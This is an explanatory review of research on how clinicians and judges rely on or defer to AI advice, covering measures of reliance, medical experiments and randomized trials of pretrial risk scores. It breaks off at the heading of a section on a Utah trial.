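# How clinicians and judges come to defer to AI advice, and how trust in it spreads among colleagues

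## What deference to AI advice is and how it is measured

Hospitals and courts increasingly give professionals decision-support software, which produces a score, an alert or a recommendation on a case but leaves the decision to them. Deference to AI advice means adopting the software's recommendation in place of one's own judgment. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science study deference because the software's value depends on how people use it as well as on its accuracy. Doctors gain nothing from an accurate tool if they ignore it, but they repeat its mistakes if they always follow it.

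### A doctor and a judge

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a public primary care clinic in Singapore that began running all its chest X-rays through Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial image-reading system, in January 2025. When the doctor opens an X-ray in the usual viewer, a heat map marks the suspicious areas next to a table of possible abnormalities. If the software classes the X-ray as normal, the doctor may read it and send the patient home without waiting for a radiologist. If the software classes it as abnormal, a radiologist reports on it the same day. The doctor can depart from either default by asking for an early report on a "normal" X-ray or acting at once on an "abnormal" one.

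The clinic had set the alarm threshold low so that the software would miss few abnormal films. In earlier testing at that threshold, it flagged about 93 in 100 abnormal films but also about 28 in 100 normal ones, so a flag alone is weak evidence of an abnormality. A radiologist eventually reads every film. For films classed as normal, the report arrives by the next day, a vetting doctor reviews it, and the clinic can recall the patient. Every case therefore has a radiologist's report within about a day, though the report may go to a colleague of the doctor who made the decision.

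At a pretrial hearing in the United States, a judge may have a risk score such as the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age, current charge and record to estimate the risk that he will miss court or be arrested again. The judge decides whether to detain him or release him, and on what conditions. Court and police records eventually show whether a released defendant returned to court and whether he was arrested again, but nobody can learn what a detained defendant would have done if released.

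### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust here means a person's belief about how good the AI's advice is. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, whatever she says she believes about it. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, credits this distinction to John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on trust in automation.

Deference is narrower than reliance. Suppose the software's heat map highlights a faint shadow on a scan, and the doctor looks again and sees the pneumonia for herself. She has relied on the software, but the judgment is still her own. If she looks again, sees no pneumonia, and prescribes antibiotics anyway because the software flagged it, she has deferred. The patient's notes may look identical in both cases, which makes deference hard to study from records.

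Trust in AI and reliance on it can also differ. A doctor who doubts the software may follow it when the waiting room is full, and one who thinks highly of it may rarely use it because she trusts her own judgment more. Questionnaires capture some of the behaviour. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they took its recommendation, which accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in what they did. Trust and reliance differed more sharply among students in the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026). They faulted AI for hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet relied on it heavily. The paper attributes the low trust to doubts about AI's competence and the heavy reliance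 to the social ease of turning to a machine.

The size of the gap between stated trust in AI and observed reliance on it is still unknown for clinicians, as opposed to students. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 empirical studies, of which only 57 measured trust explicitly. Of those 57, 41 used self-report, 17 looked at behaviour such as overriding the AI, and 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's performance (some did more than one). From this evidence, the reviewers could not establish the gap's size or direction. They warn against treating a rise in reported trust as proof that clinicians follow the right advice.

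Loose use of the word "trust" adds to the difficulty. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report how often people "trust" a chatbot, but their experiments recorded whether the chatbot had persuaded the participant to accept its answer, which is reliance rather than trust.

### Errors in both directions

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Calibrated reliance, which much of the literature calls appropriate reliance, means following the advice when it is better than one's own judgment and not otherwise.

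Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in 2015, is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. Algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg, Minson and Moore in 2019, is the tendency to prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, at least before seeing the algorithm err.

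Over-reliance, the error of accepting wrong advice, is different from automation bias, the tendency to accept advice without enough checking, which people use to explain such errors. A doctor who carefully checks a false flag against the patient's symptoms and an older film, and still accepts it, has over-relied without automation bias. A judge who accepts a score without checking it has shown automation bias even if the score is correct, but a count of over-reliance won't include the case because it covers only wrong advice.

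### The measures

Most experiments follow a procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is whoever makes the decision. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found a stepwise design of this kind in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed.

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch rate covers only the cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI, and gives the share in which she then changed to its answer. For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice:

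weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 30 percent, sees an AI estimate of 80 percent, and settles on 60 percent. She has moved 30 of the 50 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice. Like the agreement rate and the switch rate, it doesn't measure whether the advice was good.

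Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates in 2023 to fill that gap, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains them. The calculation uses only cases in which exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at first. It leaves out cases of initial agreement because they don't show whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same. When only the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person corrected their answer. When only the person was right, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which they kept their answer. Both rates run from 0 to 1.

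### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a doctor must call each of 100 X-rays normal or abnormal. On first reading, she and the AI are both right in 60 cases, only the AI is right in 25, only the doctor is right in 10, and neither is right in 5. Working alone, the doctor therefore gets 70 right and the AI gets 85.

She then sees the AI's answers. Of the 25 cases in which only the AI is right, she switches to its answer in 20, so her relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 0.8. Of the 10 in which only she is right, she keeps her answer in 4, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. If she keeps her other 65 answers, 60 of which are right, her final score is 60 + 20 + 4 = 84.

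The advice helped her get 14 more cases right, but she would have got one more right by copying the AI without looking at any films. By keeping her own answer when the AI disagreed, she avoided 4 of its errors but refused 5 corrections. If she had always known whether she or the AI was right, she would have got 95 cases right.

Her final answers match the AI's in 91 cases (60 + 20 + 6 + 5), but 65 of those answers already matched before she saw any advice. A hospital auditor who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that she had stopped thinking for herself. Competent readers of the same films often agree, and the more accurate they are, the more often they agree. Two readers who are each right in 95 percent of yes-or-no cases, and whose errors are independent, will agree about 90 percent of the time without seeing each other's answers.

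The agreement rate also doesn't show which advice she took. The table compares her with two other doctors who make the same first readings and also end up matching the AI in 91 cases.

| | Switches to right advice (of 25) | Switches to wrong advice (of 10) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor in the example | 20 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 84 |
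| More discerning doctor | 25 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 94 |
| Less discerning doctor | 16 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 76 |

The switch rate does not distinguish them either, since each of the three changed their answer in 26 of 35 disagreements. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme case. If an AI is right 66.7 percent of the time and people follow it 66.7 percent of the time, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 percent, if they override only its correct answers, to 100 percent, if they override only its mistakes.

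Even the number of over-reliant decisions depends on the definition used. The doctor in the example gave up a right answer for wrong advice 6 times, and in another 5 cases she and the AI made the same mistake. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, all 11 are over-reliance. Under Schemmer's scheme, only the first 6 are. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 10 studies count shared mistakes, 10 leave them out, and 2 use another scheme, so over-reliance rates from different papers are often not comparable.

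### What the rates leave out

A person can reach the apparent ideal, a score of 1 on both rates, only if she can tell good advice from bad. Suppose all 35 disagreements look alike to the doctor. The AI is right in 25 of them, so her best policy is to follow it every time. That gives her 85 correct answers but a relative self-reliance of zero, which looks like extreme over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical footing, and they separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she can distinguish its good advice from its bad. Biswas similarly points out that someone who always takes the best action given the odds will still sometimes accept a wrong answer. A low rate of self-reliance may therefore mean that the doctor lacked something to check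 the advice against, such as an earlier film. In that case, urging her to be more sceptical would make her results worse.

Both rates require knowing a person's answer before they saw the advice, which ordinary practice seldom records. In the Singapore clinic, the AI's heat map appears in the same viewer as the X-ray, and no step in the workflow records what the doctor thought before seeing the heat map. A court file may hold the score and the ruling but not the judge's view before she saw the score. Field researchers can then measure only how often decisions match the recommendation or, equivalently, how often they depart from it, which is called the override rate.

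In two-step laboratory experiments, researchers ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, and asking may itself change behaviour. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) lists committing to an answer in advance among the strategies that reduce over-reliance. If so, these experiments probably understate how much people over-rely on advice that is on the screen from the start. The choice of participants is another limitation, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers. Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions also last a single session, as de Jong points out, whereas a clinician or a judge may use the same tool for years.

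### Where professionals learn what a tool is worth

Over that time a professional can learn about the tool from her own cases, from her colleagues, and from the institutions that build it, buy it or tell her to use it. The Singapore doctors mentioned all these sources to Kuang and colleagues. A professional's own cases are the most direct source, but they can mislead her if she doesn't find out what the correct answers were. In the 100-case example, a doctor who judged the software by whether it matched her own reading would give it credit for the 5 cases in which both were wrong and mark it down for the 25 in which only the software was right.

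Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists at two European hospitals, all of whom had worked with AI. Seventeen said that accuracy and reliability affected their trust in it, and 10 said that colleagues' opinions did, particularly good experiences reported by people they knew or respected. Sixteen said that the institution behind the tool mattered, by which they chiefly meant its developer, and they preferred universities and other non-commercial bodies to private companies. Because these counts record which influences on trust the radiologists brought up, they do not show how strongly any of them affects reliance. Two radiologists said that a reputable institution might persuade them to try a system, but that whether they adopted it would depend on its accuracy.

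## When clinicians follow automated advice and when they reject it

Interviews show what radiologists think influences them. To learn what changes their decisions, researchers have varied whether the advice is correct, who seems to have given it, when it appears and what evidence comes with it. Each of these matters at a different moment in a case. The clinician forms a first impression, sees the software's answer, compares it with her own, may check it, and then makes a decision she is accountable for.

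### The first impression

Experienced clinicians have firmer impressions of their own to weigh against the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a test of this by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

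| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the readers. Even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect may not carry over to practice, because the simulated product made no errors at first, which encouraged readers to trust it, and was then wrong in 30 percent of the later cases.

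A hospital can also protect a clinician's first impression by having her record it before she sees the software's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this order in a randomized trial with 70 US physicians, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other group answered first with conventional resources, then read the model's analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with their answers, which they could keep or revise. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored both the diagnosis and the quality of the reasoning.

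The group that saw the AI first averaged 85 percent and the group that saw it second averaged 82 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Before seeing the AI, the second group had averaged 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. Years of experience made no significant difference to the scores.

These results leave open whether recording a first answer protects physicians against wrong advice. The model alone scored 90 percent according to the paper's abstract and 87 percent according to its results section, so physicians who deferred to it would usually have gained. A test would have to include wrong advice and vary whether physicians answer before or after seeing the model's advice. The model's second opinion was also not fully independent. Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that the model drew on the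 physician's answers, despite an instruction to analyse the case by itself first. A physician may then mistake the model's repetition of her own first impression for confirmation.

### Who the advice seems to come from

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether clinicians respond differently to the same advice when they believe it comes from a machine rather than a colleague. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each diagnosed eight X-rays, with a short case history and a piece of advice visible from the start. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

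Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The label did not significantly change how often either group's final diagnosis was right, but the accuracy of the advice changed it a great deal. About 28 percent of the radiologists and 42 percent of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Some of them might have made the same mistakes without advice, but the experiment did not test this.

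A randomized study of internal medicine faculty has since produced a similar result for consultation advice, which generalists seek from specialists. According to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), the physicians rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was AI or a human specialist.

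Gaube's internal and emergency physicians already rated advice under the two labels about equally in 2021, so the two studies don't show that doctors have warmed to AI since then. The radiologists rated AI advice lower, but they were judging advice in their own specialty, whereas an internist who asks for a consultation wants knowledge that she lacks. In both studies, the label made little difference to what physicians did.

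Clinicians may still care whether an alert is labelled as AI. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), 8 of 11 intensive-care and emergency clinicians preferred the version of a mock alert that didn't mention AI. The versions also differed in other ways, and a preference between two mock-ups is weak evidence about which one a clinician would follow.

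The larger change since 2021 is in what experiments can measure. Gaube and colleagues used advice from human experts and showed it to clinicians from the start. More recent studies use real models' output, including its errors, and several record the clinician's own answer before showing the advice, so researchers can see which answers the advice changed.

### Two answers side by side

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. After answering a question alone, the physician saw the answer of CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to the sources it found. The physician then kept or revised the first answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

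In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was wrong and the AI, CORA, was right. Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of these, a relative AI reliance of 64.3 percent. In another 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these, a relative self-reliance of 64.6 percent, and in the other 17 they gave up a correct answer they had already committed to.

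Still, the physicians ended up wrong more often by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They rejected 61 of CORA's corrections and adopted 17 of its errors. The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 percent), about five percentage points better than the physicians who consulted it.

An earlier trial found a wider gap between a model and its users. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how researchers in 2024 gave half of 50 physicians access to the language model GPT-4 alongside conventional resources. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76 percent for physicians with the model and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

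Some of the advice that physicians seemed to reject in the 2024 study may be advice they never obtained. They had to question the model themselves, and the investigators suggested that many lacked practice in doing so. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians pasted in the case, and the customised model was set up to return a ranked analysis. Both groups in that trial did clearly better than with conventional resources.

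Moving toward the software's answer doesn't always make clinicians more accurate either. Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe a test in *Nothing works without the doctor* in which 14 kidney-transplant physicians estimated each patient's risk of rejecting or losing the transplant within 90 days, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Their estimates moved closer to the software's but became no better at separating the patients who had these problems from those who did not. The software did better than the physicians at this, so they had presumably moved toward its predictions too little or in the wrong cases.

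A physician's confidence in her own answer ought to help her choose between that answer and the advice. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, and less confident when they had relied on wrong advice. Many followed the wrong advice despite having some doubt.

Reports of how often clinicians adopt an AI's mistakes vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. Chanda's physicians gave up 17 correct answers after wrong AI advice, which is 35 percent of the 48 cases in which this could happen but only 2.3 percent of all decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 percent. The paper reports a rate of about 7 percent, which is 38 overturned correct judgments divided by all 560 judgments made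 with AI support, including those in which the AI was right.

How often clinicians are misled also depends on how accurate the software is. In a randomized trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 observations with the help of a model that was wrong in only 120 of them. The paper reports 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong output. That is 10 percent of the observations in which the model was wrong but only 0.2 percent of all observations, mainly because the model was rarely wrong.

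### Checking the advice

A clinician who disagrees with the software, or doubts her own answer, can check the advice before deciding. Developers try to help by showing reasons for the recommendation, such as a heat map or a list of sources. Strong and colleagues found that 53 of the 140 studies in their review dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 found that such features made the output easier to interpret or improved accuracy, and 22, including some of the same studies, found that some formats added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance.

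Chanda and colleagues' study shows how the same explanation can lead clinicians either to follow advice or to reject it. Before giving a final answer, each physician judged whether CORA's sources supported its statements.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
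| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had good reason to give weight to the sources. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 65.8 percent of the time when they did not. Checking the sources caught many errors, but it did not protect against wrong answers whose sources looked convincing. In those cases, the physicians gave up a correct answer 15 times out of 23, though this is a small sample. The physicians also judged the support themselves, so a physician already persuaded by an answer may have read its sources more generously.

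Heat maps have done less to expose errors. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Heat maps showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help. A heat map doesn't show whether the model interpreted those areas correctly. Written explanations can also mislead. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

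More recent systems show more of their working. An "agentic" model can call on outside tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, and the user can see what the tools returned. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three US physicians review 315 cases with medical images. For each case, the physicians ranked three systems' answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The systems were OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 with its tools switched off, and GPT-4o, which showed no reasoning. In 84 percent of cases, the physicians judged o3's reasoning more trustworthy with tools than without, most often because it cited literature or guidelines.

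The paper counts a wrong answer as over-reliance if the physician ranked it first, and a right answer as aversion if she ranked it second or third. It reports over-reliance as a percentage of wrong answers and aversion as a percentage of right ones.

| | Over-reliance, as a share of wrong answers | Aversion, as a share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 23.9% (49 answers) | 4.6% (5 answers) |
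| o3 without tools | 27.4% (67 answers) | 52.9% (37 answers) |

The tools made a large difference to aversion and only a small one to over-reliance. But the ranking may explain much of the aversion result. When both versions of o3 gave the right answer, only one could come first, so the other was counted as a case of aversion even if the physician would gladly have used it. The ranking may also have inflated over-reliance, because one answer had to come first even when all three were wrong. That must have happened often, since o3 was right in only 34.9 percent of cases with its tools. The physicians did not treat patients or give their own diagnoses, so the figures measure which answer they preferred, and only indirectly whether they would have deferred to it.

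Training might make clinicians better at checking AI advice, but in one trial it did not fully protect them from flawed suggestions. Bihorac also describes this trial, run in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the suggestions. In one case the AI supported a wrong diagnosis with an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that was not in the file. The physicians with flawed suggestions averaged 73.3 percent and those with accurate ones 84.9 percent. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

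Checking also takes time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate at which participants overturned correct judgments stayed at about 7 percent under time pressure, but their estimates ended up further from the truth. This result is tentative because the researchers had too little data left after filtering to run their planned statistical tests. It suggests that hurried clinicians may make worse mistakes without deferring more often, which a study that only counts changed answers would miss.

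### Severity and responsibility

Clinicians report less trust in AI when the patient is sicker. Darla and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly in intensive and emergency care, at one health system in Atlanta. For a stable patient on a ward, 75 percent said they would trust an AI's recommendation. The figure was 47 percent for a ward patient who was deteriorating, and 44 percent both for a critically ill patient in intensive care and for an emergency patient without a clear diagnosis. Trust did not differ significantly among the last three cases, so the evidence supports a drop between the stable patient and the other three, but not a steady decline.

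The respondents were few, and they were volunteers answering about imagined patients. Only 22 of them had used AI in clinical work. It is also unclear whether the severity of the illness or the difficulty of the decision put them off. When Darla and colleagues took five clinicians through a case of septic shock, the clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine early steps, such as the first fluids, but more open to it for harder choices later, such as which drug to use to raise the blood pressure.

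Darla's survey can't show whether clinicians who say they distrust AI with a critically ill patient would follow its advice anyway. Strong and colleagues showed in their review that survey answers like these are the most common evidence on trust in medical AI.

Clinicians remain responsible for the final decision. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, quotes a 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors in the United States. The policy acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain how the software reached its answer, but holds them "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. The kidney specialists whom Samhammer and colleagues interviewed also considered themselves responsible for the final decision, and 13 of the papers in Strong's review likewise assign that responsibility to the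 clinician.

How this affects deference is less clear. A doctor who will take the blame for a wrong diagnosis has a reason to check the software's answer. But if the record shows that she ignored the software's warning, she may find a mistake harder to defend than one she made by following its recommendation. Fear of liability would then make her more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was good. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability but seldom test it, so which effect is stronger is still unknown.

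### Why clinicians ignore alarms

Almost all of these results come from written cases or test images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized trials of language models in diagnosis also use fixed text or structured tasks instead of a consultation in progress. Only 11 of the 140 studies in Strong's review focused on putting a tool into practice.

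Studies in working clinics often can't tell whether a physician rejected the AI's advice or never saw it. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, an AI system takes a patient's history before a video visit and places suggestions in the medical record for the physician. *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025) explains that the system withholds suggestions when its confidence is low. In a study of 461 visits, raters often judged the AI's recommendations better than the physicians' decisions. But *AI matches, sometimes beats physicians*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the researchers couldn't confirm whether physicians had looked at the suggestions before deciding. Decisions that differed from the AI's therefore can't all be counted as rejections of its advice.

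Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested for deference by comparing physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. Classification analysis barely distinguished the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's text wholesale. It is weaker evidence against deference in individual cases, because a few decisions could have changed, some for the better and some for the worse, while the notes stayed similar overall.

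With alarms, people usually worry that clinicians will ignore them. Strong and colleagues report that frequent false alarms added to the work of reviewing alerts, and that some clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to adopt the tool. The same doctor could plausibly follow a wrong AI reading of a mammogram and dismiss a correct warning on the ward without changing her mind about AI. The main reason is that the two kinds of advice differ in how often they are right.

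Suppose an alarm with the error rates of the Singapore clinic's X-ray software (93 in 100 abnormal cases flagged, and 28 in 100 normal ones) monitors 1,000 patients for some condition. The share of its warnings that are right then depends on how common the condition is:

| Patients with the condition, of 1,000 | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
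| 500 | 465 | 140 | 77% |
| 100 | 93 | 252 | 27% |
| 20 | 19 | 274 | 6% |

Experiments tend to resemble the first row. The advice was right in six of eight cases in Gaube's study and seven of eight in Chanda's, so a participant who followed it would usually be right. An alarm for a rare emergency is closer to the last row. A nurse who dismisses it will be right about 94 times in 100, and each false alarm gives her another reason to dismiss the next one.

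The effort involved may push in the same direction. A doctor reading an X-ray has to give an answer, and the software offers one, whereas an alarm interrupts other work, which she can resume by closing the window. In Darla's survey, 91 percent of respondents said it was highly important that a tool not disrupt their work, and one nurse interviewed said people would avoid a tool that made them click more. Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred to choose whether to accept an alert's recommendation rather than have it apply unless they opted out.

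A clinician who is right to doubt most alarms may still be wrong to ignore them. Suppose that missing one case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, does as much harm as 20 unnecessary work-ups. If p is the chance that an alarm is correct, acting on it is worthwhile when

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which holds whenever p is above 1/21, or just under 5 percent. At 6 percent the clinician should act, even though most of the patients she examines will turn out not to have sepsis. If the work-up were riskier, or the alarm only a little less accurate, she would be right to ignore it. A hospital that knows only how often its staff override the alarm can't tell which of these situations it is in. It also needs to know how many of the overridden alarms were correct and what each missed case costs.

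## When judges follow risk scores and when they override them

Counting how often judges override a risk score doesn't show which overrides were mistakes, and hospitals that count overridden alarms have the same problem. But research on judges has an advantage over most research on clinicians, because researchers in two US trials showed or withheld the score at random in real cases and could therefore measure how much the score itself changed decisions.

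Most of the evidence concerns simple scores of this kind in the United States. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found only one working system that used more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Language models reached judges later, and the research has mostly measured how much judges use them.

### What the Public Safety Assessment gives a judge

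Both trials used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk score. Researchers funded by the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures built it, and judges in dozens of US jurisdictions receive it. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about the defendant's charges and record, but not race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

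The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction uses its own formula to turn them into a recommendation, based on local resources and how much risk local officials will tolerate. The judge receives the recommendation along with the scores and the facts behind them, and is free to reject it.

Judges have good reasons not to follow every recommendation, including that the scores are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, in which a standard measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The measure is the chance that a defendant who later missed court or was arrested had a higher score than one who did neither, so 0.5 would be no better than a coin toss.

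Another reason to override a recommendation is that a high risk score doesn't show that bail would help. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that a risk score predicts only what would happen without bail. Some defendants would be arrested again either way, and bail might make an arrest more likely for others. A judge who fully believes the score may therefore still reject the recommendation, which is a case of high trust and low reliance.

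### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a defendant's first hearing chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call a trial there the first randomized field trial of risk scores in judicial decisions. The judge saw the PSA in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones, and defendants did not know which group they were in. Only one judge took part, as Raji and Liu note in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

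Kosuke Imai and colleagues published a first analysis in 2023. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a slightly updated set of 1,891 cases. The researchers could calculate the PSA's recommendation even when the judge had not seen it. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases with the score and 69.9 percent without.

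The judge's decisions agreed with the score in 75.5 percent of cases when the judge saw it, 5.6 percentage points more than when the judge did not (standard error 2.0). That difference is the score's influence. The 75.5 percent alone would greatly exaggerate it, because the judge would have made most of those decisions anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review reports 70 percent agreement when the judge saw the score, but in the trial's table that is the rate for cases in which the judge did not see it.

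Judges and risk scores often agree because they use much of the same information. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, though it did not test AI advice. After the researchers set aside decisions that no simple rule explained, a short set of rules based on facts such as age and pending cases reproduced at least 85 percent of the decisions for each of 17 magistrates. A judge who already weighs a defendant's age and record will often reach the same conclusion as the PSA without seeing it.

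If the score only moved the Dane County judge toward its recommendation, it changed about one decision in 18. Those decisions were roughly 19 percent of the cases in which the judge would otherwise have disagreed with the score. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study seem to have been easier to sway, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. When the AI gave wrong advice, they abandoned 35 percent of their correct answers.

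The judge was more likely to follow the PSA's recommendation when given the score, whether it was for cash bail or a signature bond. These changes largely cancelled out, so the overall share of defendants who got cash bail barely changed, at 25.2 percent without the score and 25.6 percent with it. Looking only at the overall share would wrongly suggest that the judge ignored the PSA.

### Why the score did not reduce errors

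Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. The judge could grant a signature bond to a defendant who then missed court or was arrested, or could set cash bail for one who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Court records can't show the second kind of error (the problem of selective labels), but the random design still allows a comparison:

unnecessary cash bail = all defendants who would do well on a signature bond − those who received one and did well

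The first number on the right is unknown. But because the researchers assigned cases at random, it should be the same share of both groups, so it cancels out when they subtract one group's error rate from the other's. They can therefore estimate how much the score changed the judge's errors without knowing how many errors the judge made.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. The score changed so few decisions that even if every change had been for the better, the error rate would have fallen by only about 5.6 percentage points. They used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method, with the final analysis still to come.

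Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the PSA would have led to significantly more errors than the judge made, for both missed court dates and violent arrests. It would mainly have meant setting cash bail for more people who didn't need it. This comparison counts an unnecessary bail and a wrongful release as equally bad. By that standard, the judge was right to resist many of the PSA's harsher recommendations, though a county that cared much more about preventing violent crime might disagree.

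### The Utah trial

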